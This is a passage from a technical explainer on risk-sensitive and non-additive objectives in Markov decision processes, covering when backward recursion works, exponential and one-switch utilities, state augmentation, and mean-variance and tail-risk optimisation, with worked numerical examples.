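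With 10,000 runs, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing the bad outcome, in which case it estimates the certainty equivalent as 0. If it sees the outcome once, its estimate is −10.8. No result of 10,000 runs gives an estimate near the correct value.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows exponentially in the worst case with |a|/(1 − γ), the size of the coefficient times the largest possible discounted total. The result applies to the objective that reapplies the certainty equivalent at each step.

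For finite horizons, Fei and colleagues proved lower bounds on regret, the total value an agent loses while it learns. These bounds also grow exponentially with the risk coefficient and the horizon, but they describe worst cases. Learning can be much easier when bad outcomes are common or mild.

Large exponentials also magnify errors when the agent knows the model but approximates it. Marthe and colleagues show that storing a distribution as N points causes an error no larger than a quantity proportional to the steepest slope of the utility function. For exponential utility, that slope grows exponentially with the range of possible totals. For the conditional value at risk at the 10 per cent level, the corresponding factor is always 10.

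Thoppe and colleagues give two learning algorithms for their equation and prove that both converge to its solution. One keeps a fast-moving average of the exponentials and slowly moves its value estimates towards the logarithm of that average. The other learns x directly. The first algorithm's expected error shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of samples. They prove a comparable rate for the second only in a simplified version with a single unknown.

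The constants in such results can be enormous. In an example with rewards as low as −10 and γ = 0.9, the general bounds allow any value of x between about 1/67,000 and 67,000. If γ were 0.99, the upper limit would be close to 10^44.

### Risk attitudes that ignore wealth

A more basic objection is that exponential utility may not match the agent's preferences. Economists often measure risk aversion by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −U″(x)/U′(x), which can change with wealth x. For √x, the coefficient is 1/(2x), so the agent becomes less risk-averse as it gets richer. For exponential utility, it equals the constant a at every level of wealth.

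One coefficient therefore has to fit both small and large stakes. Liu and Koenig give the example of someone who prefers a sure $4.5 million to an even chance of $10 million, and represent this with a coefficient of about 0.0000003 per dollar. At that coefficient, an even chance of $100 is worth $49.9996, so the person is practically risk-neutral about small amounts. Someone who would sell an even chance of $100 for $49 has a coefficient of about 0.0008. If that person's utility were exponential, they would also sell an even chance of $10 million for $900.

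When the stakes are small compared with wealth, the risk-aversion coefficient hardly changes, so an exponential with a fixed coefficient is a good substitute for the agent's actual utility. For an agent with square-root utility and wealth of 10,000, a gain of 100 lowers the coefficient only from 0.0000500 to 0.0000495. The approximation is poor in the 0-or-96 example because the agent starts with nothing, and the first payment can greatly change its attitude to risk.

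Independence from wealth can also be useful. A company with many separate projects may want each manager to decide without waiting for the results of the others. With exponential utility and independent projects, deciding separately is as good for the company as deciding jointly, because the certainty equivalent of all the projects together is the sum of their individual certainty equivalents.

The agent could also recalculate the coefficient *a* whenever its wealth changes. But it would then plan with one coefficient and act with another, and might abandon the plan partway. To avoid this, it would have to plan for the coefficient it will have at each level of wealth, which puts the accumulated reward back into the state.

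Hau and colleagues prefer EVaR to a fixed coefficient because its ranking of gambles does not depend on the unit of money. At α = 0.3, the EVaR of an even chance of winning 10 is 1.05, and that of an even chance of winning a million is about 105,000. The exponential agent with a = 0.1 values them at 3.80 and 6.93. Finding a good policy for EVaR typically required solving 20 to 50 exponential problems, which took a few seconds in their tests. But adding a sure amount to every outcome still raises EVaR by exactly that amount, so the agent's wealth still has no effect on which gambles it accepts. A sum of exponentials with different coefficients makes the agent take more risk as it gets richer, but only if the agent remembers its past rewards.

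## Which other rules for combining rewards allow the same recursion?

With exponential utility, the rewards along a trajectory are still added, and only the evaluation of the total changes. In other problems, adding the rewards gives the wrong objective. A network path is only as fast as its slowest link, a lander's heating depends on its top speed, and savings grow by the product of yearly factors. Backward recursion still works for such problems if the rule for combining rewards meets three requirements. In what follows, r ⊕ y is the value of a reward r followed by a remainder worth y.

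- Splitting: the value of a sequence depends only on its first reward and the value of the remainder.
- Order: a better remainder never makes the whole worse. If y ≤ y′, then r ⊕ y ≤ r ⊕ y′.
- Averaging: if the remainder is a gamble, the agent can average it first and combine the result with r afterwards.

The operations researcher L. G. Mitten described splitting and order in 1964, calling them separability and monotonicity. These two conditions are enough for the recursion to work when nothing is random and the process ends. The agent then picks the action that maximises r(s, a) ⊕ V(s′), where V(s′) is the best value obtainable from the next state.

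Averaging is much more restrictive. For an expected value, it means that E[r ⊕ Y] = r ⊕ E[Y] for every gamble Y. If Y is x with probability p and y otherwise, this becomes

r ⊕ (px + (1 − p)y) = p(r ⊕ x) + (1 − p)(r ⊕ y)

which holds for all x, y and p only if r ⊕ y is a straight line in y. The rule must therefore have the form c + my, where c and m may depend on the current step but not on y, and order requires that m is not negative. The sum has m = 1, the discounted sum has m = γ, and the product has c = 0 and m = r. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived nearly the same form from memorylessness, with m strictly positive. The maximum does not fit, because the larger of 3 and y stays at 3 until y passes 3 and rises only after that.

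Rosas and colleagues give a more general version of the test, which also covers other ways of averaging and other kinds of state. It has three conditions:

- Condition D (dynamics): some summary of the past, which the agent can update at every step, determines the probabilities of the next state. In a Markov decision process, the current state is such a summary.
- Condition R (return): some updatable summary determines each step's reward, and the combination rule is associative, so (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z equals x ⊕ (y ⊕ z).
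- Condition A (aggregation): the agent can average over chance one stage at a time, and can take a known reward out of the average.

The two summaries together form the state for the recursion. Discounting shows why the return may need its own summary. The operation x + 0.9y is not associative, since three rewards of 1 give 2.8 if the first two are combined first and 2.71 if the last two are. Rosas and colleagues therefore keep the current discount γ^t in the summary, multiply each reward by it, and combine the results with ordinary addition.

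An objective can satisfy one half of Condition A without the other. With square-root utility, the agent can compute certainty equivalents in stages but can't take out a known reward, because the value it puts on a gamble depends on how much it already has. With conditional value at risk, the agent can take out a known reward unchanged but can't compute the objective in stages.

An agent that considers only the worst case satisfies Condition A with any rule that preserves order, because the worst result for the remaining steps always leads to the worst overall result. For processes that end, the table shows which common rules allow a recursion on the original states to find the best policy.

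| Rule | Nothing random | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | yes |
| Product of non-negative factors | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum | yes | no | yes |
| Minimum | yes | no | yes |
| Mean, if the length can vary | no | no | no |

### Maximum and minimum

Suppose a router can send a message over a link that carries 100 megabits per second or one that carries 50. The 100-megabit link leads to a router whose best onward path carries 40, and the 50-megabit link leads to one whose best onward path carries 55. The first route carries min(100, 40) = 40 and the second carries min(50, 55) = 50, so the recursion correctly selects the 50-megabit link.

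Bellman's principle of optimality is slightly too strong for this problem, because the remaining decisions don't have to be optimal. Once the message has crossed a link with capacity 10, every onward path with capacity of at least 10 is equally good. The recursion still works because choosing the best onward path never makes the result worse.

Taking the maximum reward does not allow the same recursion when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the expected value of its largest single reward. It receives 0 or 3 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that gives 7 or 0 with equal probability.

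| Peak so far | Expected peak with the sure 4 | Expected peak with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

After a reward of 3, the agent can't end with less than 3, so it risks little by gambling. The best policy gambles only after a 3 and scores 4.5. A recursion on the original states compares 4 with 3.5, always takes the sure 4, and scores 4. Always gambling also requires no memory and scores higher, at 4.25.

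The reversal is easier to understand if we break the expected peak into thresholds. When the rewards are whole numbers, the expected peak equals the probability that the peak reaches 1, plus the probability that it reaches 2, and so on. Each of these probabilities passes the test by itself, because only future rewards matter until the agent reaches the threshold, and nothing matters after that.

But different thresholds favour different actions. The sure 4 is better for reaching thresholds 1 to 4, and the gamble is better for reaching 5 to 7. From a peak of 0, the sure 4 reaches four thresholds, while the gamble has an even chance of reaching seven. From a peak of 3, the sure 4 adds one threshold, while the gamble has an even chance of adding four.

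The thresholds also make a fixed Markov policy easy to evaluate, with one backward pass per threshold. The number of thresholds is at most the number of distinct rewards, whereas the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The minimum has a similar problem, except that an earlier bottleneck limits what the agent can gain, rather than an earlier peak protecting it from losses. Suppose the agent can choose a last link with a sure capacity of 4 or one with an even chance of 10 or 0. By itself, the gamble has the higher expected capacity, 5 against 4. But if an earlier link has a capacity of only 5, the gamble gives the whole path a capacity of 5 or 0, with a mean of 2.5, so the sure 4 is better.

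In 2006, Quah and Quek proposed an early learning method for the expected discounted peak reward. According to *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they wrongly exchanged the expectation and the maximum, so they in effect optimised the peak of the expected rewards.

In the example, always gambling gives expected rewards of 1.5 and 3.5. The peak of these expected rewards is 3.5, but the expected peak is 4.25. Always taking the sure 4 gives 4 by either measure. Exchanging the peak and the expectation therefore reverses the ranking of the two policies. Gottipati and colleagues pointed out the error in 2020, and later work corrected it by adding information about the past, such as the running peak, to the state.

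Tang and colleagues regard both the peak of the expected rewards and the expected peak reward as useful objectives. Suppose a laboratory grows a thousand cultures. If it must harvest them all on the same day, it wants the highest average yield it can get on a single day, which is the peak of the expected rewards. If it can harvest each culture at its own best moment, it wants a high expected peak.

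The peak of the expected rewards is easy to optimise. For each step, the agent solves an additive problem in which only that step's reward counts, then picks the solution with the highest expected reward. For the expected peak, Tang and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of future peaks. This distribution is enough to evaluate a policy but not to choose the best one. In the example, the agent's best choice depends on whether it first received 0 or 3, even though it knows both distributions exactly.

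### Products

An expected product of non-negative factors has a recursion much like the one for exponential utility. If f is the factor for the current step, then

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) f(s, a, s′) V(s′)

with V = 1 after the last step. This requires that the future depends on the past only through the state. Suppose savings grow by a factor of 1.5 in good years and 0.5 in bad years, good and bad years always alternate, and the first year is equally likely to be either. After two years, the savings are always 0.75 of the original amount. But each year's factor averages 1, so a model whose state leaves out the previous year would predict 1 × 1 = 1.

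An investor may not want to maximise expected savings. Suppose that each year they can put all their savings in either a deposit, which multiplies them by 1.05, or shares, which multiply them by 2 or 0.4 with equal probability, independently of other years. The table gives the certainty equivalent of one year's factor for three utility functions.

| Objective | Shares | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| E[W] | 1.2 | 1.05 |
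| E[√W] | 1.047 | 1.05 |
| E[log W] | 0.894 | 1.05 |

Here W is the final amount. An investor who maximises E[W] buys shares every year, and the expected value of W after ten years is 6.19 times the original amount. In the median case, with five good and five bad years, the investor ends with 0.33 times the original amount. Investors with either of the other objectives choose the deposit.

None of the three investors needs to know how much they have already made. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so E[log W] is an ordinary additive value. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so E[√W] also has a recursion of the form above, with √f in place of f. Square-root utility failed in the 0-or-96 example because the payments were added, but it works here because the factors are multiplied. Other powers of W work for the same reason. If the investor also saves a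 fixed part of their salary each year, the final amount is no longer a product. E[W] still allows the recursion, because each year's new amount is a straight-line function of the previous one, but E[√W] does not.

When rewards are multiplied, the recursion for evaluating a fixed policy still works with negative factors, but the one for finding the best policy can fail. Suppose a circuit's first amplifier has a gain of −2, so it doubles the signal and inverts it. If Y is the gain of the rest of the circuit, the expected overall gain under a fixed policy is E[−2Y] = −2E[Y]. But if an agent can choose a gain of 3 or 1 for the rest, the overall gain is −6 or −2, so the larger remaining gain gives the smaller product. To maximize the product, the agent must therefore know whether the product so far is negative.

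### The mean

The recursion fails for the mean reward per step, even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can finish with one step that gives 5 or with ten steps that give 4 each. The short ending has the higher mean, 5 against 4. If a step with a reward of 0 comes first, the long ending has the higher mean, 40/11 ≈ 3.64 against 5/2 = 2.5, because a zero lowers the mean less in a longer sequence. The recursion chooses the ending before it accounts for the 0, so it wrongly chooses the short one.

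The mean doesn't allow the simple recursion. To compute the mean of the whole sequence, the agent needs to know how many steps remain, as well as the current reward and the mean of the remaining rewards. Tang and colleagues handle this by passing several statistics backwards instead of one value. An update rule combines the current reward with the statistics of the remaining rewards, and a final formula converts the updated statistics into a score.

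| Score | Statistics | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | length n, sum s | s/n |
| Variance within a trajectory | n, s, sum of squares q | q/n − (s/n)² |
| Range | highest reward h, lowest reward l | h − l |
| k-th highest reward | the k highest rewards | the lowest of these |

For the short ending, the length and sum start at (0, 0), become (1, 5) after the last reward, and become (2, 5) after the first, so the mean is 5/2 = 2.5. Unlike the rule in Condition R, the update does not have to be associative, because it always works from the last reward to the first. Some scores cannot be computed from any fixed number of statistics. Tang and colleagues give as examples the median and the semivariance, which measures variation on only one side of the mean.

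For a fixed policy in a deterministic process, the method gives the exact score. In a stochastic process, the statistics are random, so the agent has to pass their joint distribution backwards, not just their expected values. The expected Sharpe ratio, for example, generally differs from the ratio calculated from those expected values.

### Choosing actions with several statistics

Tang and colleagues also give an equation for the best policy, in which the agent compares the scores its actions lead to and keeps the statistics of the best one. They derive it for an optimal policy, defined as one at least as good as any other from every state. No such policy exists in the example with the 5 and the ten 4s, because taking the ten 4s is best from the start but taking the 5 is best from the next state. The equation still has a solution, but its mean from the start is 2.5, below the 3.64 from taking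 the ten 4s.

A separate proof shows that the equation has only one solution, apart from differences that a chosen distance measure ignores. The distance must respect the ranking of the statistics, and it must shrink by at least a constant factor when the same reward is put in front of two reward sequences. The discounted maximum meets these conditions. For example, if two sequences have discounted maximums of 10 and 6 and γ = 0.9, putting a reward of 7 in front of each gives 9 and 7, which reduces the gap from 4 to 2. Without discounting, an endless process can have many solutions. If the objective is the minimum reward and every reward is 5, any number up to 5 solves V = min(5, V).

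The theorem does not show that the best mean is unique, because its conditions rule out any useful distance for the mean. A distance that respects the ranking must be zero between two tied sets of statistics, and it must stay zero when the same reward precedes both. For example, a single 5 and ten 5s tie, with a mean of 5, but after a 0 their means are 2.5 and 4.55. A distance that meets the conditions would have to ignore this difference.

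The range has a similar problem, because an earlier reward can change which of two later sequences an agent prefers. An agent that wants its rewards to be as even as possible prefers a single 10, with a range of 0, to a 1 followed by a 3, with a range of 2. If it receives a 2 first, the ranges become 8 and 2, so it prefers the 1 followed by the 3.

Tang and colleagues tested several scores on a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the discounted maximum used their engines aggressively, which made hard landings more likely, while those trained on the minimum descended cautiously. Those trained on the discounted sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing, whether successful or not, produces a large reward or penalty that increases the variance. These results show that the choice of score affects behaviour, but not that any agent found the best policy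 for its score.

In the test closest to a practical application, an agent repeatedly divides its money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. It aims for a high Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Tang and colleagues compared their method with that of Nägele and colleagues, which sets each step's reward to the change in the objective, and with the differential Sharpe ratio, an older approximation. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

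| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test period |
|---|---|
| Several statistics | 1.12 ± 0.92 |
| Change in the objective | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 0.29 ± 1.22 |

The new method has the highest average, but the runs vary so much that this may be luck. With five independent runs each, the difference of 0.64 from the second method has a standard error of about 0.54. All the runs also use the same market and the same test period.

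With the Sharpe ratio, too, an earlier return can reverse the ranking of later ones. Returns of 1 and 1.4 per cent have a Sharpe ratio of 6, and returns of 3 and 5 per cent have one of 4. If a return of 4 per cent came first, the ratio over all three periods is 1.6 with the first pair and 4.9 with the second. Tang and colleagues trained the portfolio agent with a policy-gradient method, which does not rely on their equation for the best policy. But the advantage function they define, which measures how much an action improves on the policy's usual choice, is based only on the returns still to come. In this example it would be higher for the first pair even after the 4 per cent return.

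### Objectives defined by a recursion

A modeller can begin with a recursion and let it define the objective, instead of scoring whole trajectories and then looking for a recursion. QuantEcon's *Recursive Decision Processes* describes a general framework for this. The value of action a in state s is B(s, a, V), where V gives the values of future states. B can take many forms, but it must preserve order, meaning that raising V in some states never lowers B.

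Some recursions turn out to describe an additive value. One example in Rosas and colleagues replaces the maximum over actions with a softer average:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(β[r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)])

Here π₀ is a default policy, β is a positive number, and the outer sum runs over actions. The solution V is the highest expected total reward after subtracting, at every step, a penalty for departing from π₀. For a choice between rewards of 4 and 5 with β = 1 and equal default probabilities, V is 4.62. The agent chooses the larger reward with probability 0.73, which gives an average reward of 4.73 and a penalty of 0.11.

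Other recursions describe new preferences. Kreps and Porteus developed an influential family of them in 1978. In a simple case, the agent values a known reward r followed by a random future as r plus the certainty equivalent of the future's value. QuantEcon applies the idea to someone who divides wealth w between consumption c and savings:

V(w) = max over c of [ (1 − γ)u(c) + γ(E[V(w′)^(1−k)])^(1/(1−k)) ]

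Next period's wealth w′ is the savings with interest plus a random income. The number k measures risk aversion, and k = ½ gives the certainty equivalent for the square root.

The 0-or-96 example shows how such an objective differs from a utility of the total. If the agent applies the square-root certainty equivalent at each stage, without discounting, the second-stage gamble between 10 and 0 is worth 2.5, whatever came before. The table gives the certainty equivalent of two plans.

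| Plan | Utility of the total | Recursive objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 4 | 36 | 36 |
| Gamble only after 96 | 36.28 | 35.55 |

The recursive agent's best plan is to always take the sure 4. It still prefers the sure 4 after receiving 96, so it is time-consistent and needs no record of the first payment.

The recursive agent also cares about when it learns an outcome. Suppose it will receive 96 and then either 10 or 0 with equal probability, decided by a coin toss. If the toss happens after the 96 arrives, the agent values the sequence at 96 + 2.5 = 98.5. If the toss happens beforehand and the agent learns the result, it has an equal chance of a sure 106 or a sure 96, and the certainty equivalent is 100.94. The agent therefore values the early toss about 2.4 more, even though it can't act on the result. No utility of the total can express this preference, because the total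 has the same distribution in both cases.

Some people prefer to learn uncertain news early, and economists have another reason to use these objectives. When an agent maximises a discounted sum of expected utilities, the curvature of the utility function determines both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. Epstein and Zin (1989) separated the two with a recursion. Their recursion also replaces the addition of present and future with a more general average, whose own parameter determines how willing the agent is to shift consumption between periods. QuantEcon's savings example is a special case in which this average reduces to ordinary addition.

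With a finite horizon, these objectives are as easy to compute as an additive value, provided that the certainty equivalent is easy to calculate. An infinite horizon can be harder. Blackwell's argument for discounted problems requires that adding an amount c to every future value raises the result by at most γc. With the exponential certainty equivalent, the rise is exactly γc. With the square root, adding 10 to both outcomes of an even gamble between 0 and 10 raises its certainty equivalent from 2.5 to 14.57, a rise of 12.07. Discounting with γ = 0.9 reduces the rise to 10.9, which is still more than the 10 added. The recursion may still have a unique solution, but Blackwell's argument does not prove it.

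Like the square-root recursion above, nested risk measures in finance get their recursion by imposing the half of Condition A that the original measure fails. The square-root recursion makes the agent take known rewards out of the average, and nested conditional value at risk makes it average in stages. The nested value can differ greatly from the original, as with the lottery that had a conditional value at risk of 0.55 and a nested value of 0.

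## How can the remaining non-additive values be optimised?

Nested and recursive objectives restore backward recursion by changing the goal. An agent that keeps its original goal has three main options. It can add information about the past to the state, search over one extra number, or solve a series of additive problems with changing rewards.

### Adding the total to the state

To maximise E[U(W)], the agent can let the state record the reward collected so far, w, along with the original state s. It then counts no reward along the way and receives U(w) at the end. This single payment is a sum with one term, so value is additive again. Writing b for an action, the recursion is

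V_t(s, w) = max over b of Σ p(s′ | s, b) V_{t+1}(s′, w + r(s, b, s′))

with V_{T+1}(s, w) = U(w).

In the 0-or-96 example with square-root utility, the second stage now has two augmented states, one for each first payment. The recursion can therefore find the policy that gambles only after a first payment of 96, which has the best score, 6.023. The function U doesn't have to be smooth or even increasing, so the method can also maximise the probability of paying a debt.

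Adding the running total to the state increases the number of states. With 10 original states and whole-number totals from 0 to 1,000, there are 10 × 1,001 = 10,010 augmented states, which a computer can handle easily. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a general bound for whole-number rewards between −K and K. Over T steps, the total can take at most 2KT + 1 values, so the number of augmented states is at most 2KT + 1 times the original number.

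The number of possible totals can also grow exponentially. If the agent can collect 1 or nothing at the first step, 2 or nothing at the second, 4 or nothing at the third, and so on, each step doubles the number of possible totals, which reaches about 10^15 after 50 steps. Small rewards don't prevent this, because rewards of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on produce just as many totals.

Different totals can sometimes share a state. *Probabilistic Planning with Risk-Sensitive Criterion* (2016) considers the probability of staying within a budget and stores how much of it remains. Once the agent has exceeded the budget, its probability of success is zero however large the excess, so all over-budget states can share one entry.

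Rounding further reduces the number of distinct totals to track. If the agent rounds each of 50 rewards down to a multiple of 0.01, the recorded total is at most 0.5 too low. For square-root utility, an error of 0.5 changes the utility by only 0.0025 near a total of 10,000, but can change it by 0.71 near zero. If the objective is the chance of paying a debt of 100, even a tiny error can make a success look like a failure. This is why approximation guarantees usually require a continuous utility.

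In an endless process with discounting, the agent also needs to know the current discount. Laschos and colleagues report a 2014 result by Bäuerle and Rieder that the original state, the accumulated reward and the current discount are sufficient. Bäuerle and Rieder also showed that, as the horizon grows, the solutions approach the solution for the endless process, provided that U is convex or concave. Laschos and colleagues remove that condition.

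With exponential utility, the agent can ignore the reward accumulated so far and needs to track only the discount. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compute values only for the risk coefficients the agent will actually have (a, aγ, aγ² and so on), whereas older methods put a grid over all coefficients. They assume the highest possible cost after step N and work backwards from there. With a = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, their formula gives N = 54 for an error of 0.01 in the expected exponential and N = 97 for an error of 0.0001. The earlier bound by Hau and colleagues already provides a stopping rule for this problem, although Zhang, Sinha and colleagues call theirs the first. The earlier bound needs only about 17 steps for an accuracy comparable to the N = 54 case, because a risk-neutral policy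 is a better starting guess than the highest possible cost.

### Smaller summaries of the past

Some objectives depend on something other than the running total. Jones and Peet (2018), in *Extensions of the Dynamic Programming Framework*, call an objective forward separable if the agent can compute it by updating a list of numbers at every step and applying a formula at the end. Almost every objective qualifies, because the list may contain the whole history. How practical this is depends on the length of the list, and Jones and Peet identify a class of objectives for which it stays short.

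The main application is a building with solar panels and a battery. Its electricity bill has an energy charge, which varies with the time of day, and a demand charge, which is based on the highest rate of use. The energy charge is additive, so the controller needs no record of past use to account for it. For the demand charge, the controller only has to remember the highest rate so far. With 100 battery levels and 50 possible peak rates, there are 5,000 combinations.

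Without this record, the recursion can fail even when nothing is random if the objective combines a sum with a maximum. A maximum alone doesn't cause this problem. In a small example by Jones and Peet, scaled here to whole numbers, a quantity starts at 0 and can be either 0 or 2. Raising it at the first step gives a reward of 2, lowering it at the second gives 2, and raising it at the third gives 1. At the end, the agent loses an amount equal to the highest level reached.

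The best plan is to raise, lower and raise the quantity again, which earns 2 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 3. But a recursion based only on the third step weighs a gain of 1 against a loss of 2, so it leaves the quantity at 0 and ends with 2. If the state includes the peak, the recursion accounts for the fact that the agent loses the 2 whether or not it raises the quantity again.

Reward machines apply the same idea to events. A machine with 4 memory states multiplies the number of states by 4, but some tasks need many more memory states. If a robot must visit 20 places in a fixed order, the machine needs 21 memory states to record the robot's progress. If any order is allowed, the machine must record which places the robot has visited, which takes 2^20 memory states, about a million.

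A larger state doesn't always require more experience. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a reward machine's known rules to update many values from one observed step. The agent can calculate the reward and next memory state that would have followed from every possible memory state, then update the values of them all. The same method works for accumulated reward because the total doesn't affect what happens next, so one observed step can update the values for all 1,001 totals.

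### Sums of exponentials and one-switch utilities

The agent may need to know its total only roughly. Under the earlier utility U(x) = −exp(−0.1x) − exp(−0.01x), it prefers the sure 4 when its total is below about 5.4 and the gamble when its total is above that. For this choice, it only needs to know which side of the threshold its total is on.

Sums of exponentials are especially useful when the agent can't see the state. Laschos and colleagues show that the agent then needs one set of weights for each exponential. With 10 hidden states and two exponentials, it tracks 20 numbers, far fewer than a general utility requires.

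A sum of exponentials can also approximate another utility. If the two differ by at most ε over the range of possible totals, the best policy for one loses at most 2ε under the other. (Laschos and colleagues state the same bound for a policy that is itself only within ε of the best, but the loss can then reach 3ε.)

Liu and Koenig (2008), in *An Exact Algorithm for Solving MDPs under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives*, study a related family that combines a straight line with one exponential:

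U(w) = w − D exp(−aw), with D > 0 and a > 0

Here w is total wealth. These are called one-switch utilities because the preference between any two gambles changes at most once as wealth increases. The exponential term dominates when the agent is poor and the linear term when it is rich, so the agent gradually becomes risk-neutral as its wealth grows.

Liu and Koenig illustrate this with the last question of a television quiz. A contestant can leave with $500,000 or guess between two answers, which gives an even chance of $1,000,000 or $32,000. Guessing is worth $16,000 more on average. With D = 1,000,000 and a about 0.000001, the contestant should leave if their other wealth is below about $1.35 million and guess if it is above.

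Another of their examples involves repeated decisions. The owner of a house with termites can treat it for $100, which works 25 per cent of the time, or hire a professional for $1,000, which works 95 per cent of the time. The owner can also move to a termite-free house for $10,000. The owner starts with no wealth, and their utility for wealth w is w − 10^−9 × 0.997^w, which falls steeply once costs approach $10,000.

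A stationary policy has to repeat its action until it works. As with the earlier agent that pays until it reaches its goal, repeating either treatment gives an expected utility of minus infinity. The best stationary policy is therefore to move immediately. An owner who keeps track of the money spent can do better:

| Plan | Expected utility | Equivalent sure cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move at once | −21,179 | $10,000 |
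| Treat the house up to twice, then move | −17,269 | $9,860 |
| Hire a professional once, then move if necessary | −12,778 | $9,580 |

Liu and Koenig give the first two plans, but their value for the second differs slightly because they round its probabilities. The third plan shows that knowing the accumulated cost is worth more than their comparison suggests.

Their algorithm starts at very low levels of wealth, where a single stationary policy is optimal, which in this example is to move at once. It then works upwards to find the next level at which another action becomes better. Hiring a professional becomes better when wealth rises above about −$1,480. This order works because every action costs money, so the value at one level depends only on values at lower levels, which have already been computed. The algorithm finds an exact solution in a finite number of steps.

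The earlier method in Liu and Koenig's *Risk-Sensitive Planning with One-Switch Utility Functions* stores a function of wealth for each state and updates it repeatedly. In general, the method only approaches the solution, and it has no rule for when to stop. *Functional Value Iteration for Decision-Theoretic Planning with General Utility Functions* (Liu and Koenig, 2006) extends the approach beyond one-switch utilities to any utility that straight-line segments can approximate, with or without an exponential at the ends.

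### Several kinds of reward

The agent may also need to balance several kinds of reward. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give the example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. In the time available, it can complete three rides in A, two in B, or one in each. If fairness matters, the taxi might maximise the square root of the product of the numbers of rides in A and B, which is 1 for one ride in each and 0 for the other two plans.

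No weighted sum of the rides makes the balanced plan the unique best. If a ride in A is worth p and a ride in B is worth q, the balanced plan is worth p + q. It matches two rides in B only if p is at least q, and three rides in A only if q is at least 2p. These conditions can't both be true when the weights are positive.

The best action depends on both accumulated totals. Suppose the taxi can earn either 1 in each neighbourhood, or 10 in A and nothing in B. If it has earned nothing so far, the first option gives the higher product, 1 rather than 0. But if it has already earned 10 in B and nothing in A, the final products are 1 × 11 = 11 and 10 × 10 = 100, so the second option is better.

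Peng and colleagues therefore include the running total of each kind of reward in the state and round these totals to a grid. If each total ranges from 0 to 100 in whole numbers, two kinds of reward multiply the number of states by 101² = 10,201, and five multiply it by about 10 billion. For any fixed number of reward kinds, the algorithm runs in pseudopolynomial time and can get arbitrarily close to the best score if the utility is suitably continuous. It also requires a known reward for each action in each state. If rewards were random, the agent would need their whole distribution, because the average is not enough for a nonlinear utility.

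### Variance as a search over one number

Adding the total to the state isn't enough to optimise variance, because variance also depends on what happens in other branches. Xia and Yu describe a 2025 method by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz that solves this problem for rewards at the final step by making the state a probability distribution over the original states. Backward recursion then works, but there is a continuum of possible distributions, so the computation is usually intractable.

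A much cheaper solution replaces the mean in the variance with a fixed number y. The difference W − y is the sum of W − E[W], which averages to zero, and E[W] − y, which is constant. Squaring and averaging gives

E[(W − y)²] = Var(W) + (E[W] − y)²

The last term is never negative and is zero when y equals the mean. The variance is therefore the lowest value of E[(W − y)²] over all y. For an agent that maximises the mean minus c times the variance,

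E[W] − c Var(W) = max over y of E[W − c(W − y)²]

The agent can now run an outer search over y and an inner search over policies. For a fixed y, the inner objective is the expected value of a function of the total, so backward recursion on the augmented state finds the best policy.

Xia and Yu alternate between the two searches. They compute the mean of the current policy, use it as y, find the best policy for that y, and repeat. The score never falls, and the procedure stops after a finite number of rounds.

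Two plans can tie in the inner problem even when one has a better true score. This happens in the earlier lottery, with an even chance of 4 and the option of throwing away 3 after a win. Suppose c = 1 and the algorithm starts with the plan of keeping all winnings, which has a mean of 2. At y = 2, ending with 4 scores 4 − 2² = 0, and ending with 1 scores 1 − 1² = 0, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. Xia and Yu's algorithm checks for such ties and tries the alternative, which has the better true score of 0.25.

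The algorithm can still stop at a bad local optimum. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 3, and the algorithm starts with the 0. At y = 0, the 3 scores 3 − 3² = −6 and the 0 scores 0, so the agent keeps the 0 and y never changes, even though the 3 is better.

Checking many values of y avoids this problem. If the values are spaced δ apart, the best policy's mean is at most δ/2 from one of them. At that y, the best policy's inner score is at most cδ²/4 below its true score. The policy that solves the inner problem there has an inner score at least as high, and its true score is never below its inner score. The search therefore finds a policy whose true score is within cδ²/4 of the best, which is 0.0025 when c = 1 and δ = 0.1.

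For totals from 0 to 1,000, this means checking 10,001 values of y, but one calculation can cover many of them. Xia and Yu store the gap between y and the reward collected so far, instead of the reward itself. If rewards are whole numbers, one backward pass over the gaps gives the answers for y = 0.3, 1.3, 2.3 and so on, so ten passes cover the whole search. With 10 original states, each pass has about 20,000 augmented states at each step.

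The computation is even easier if the objective depends on how much the reward varies from step to step in the long run. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) studies this objective. For a fixed y, a reward r contributes r − c(r − y)² at the step where it occurs. These contributions add up, so the inner problem is an ordinary additive one on the original states. Its algorithms find the global optimum by repeatedly removing policies that can't beat the best one found so far.

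Such removals are possible because each inner solution also puts an upper limit on the true scores of other policies. A policy with mean m has a true score that exceeds its inner score by c(m − y)². If the best inner score at y is 5 and c = 1, no policy with a mean within 1 of y can have a true score above 6. If the algorithm already has a policy with a true score of 7, it can skip those policies.

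### Tail risk

The conditional value at risk allows a similar search. At level α, it equals

max over y of { y − E[max(y − W, 0)]/α }

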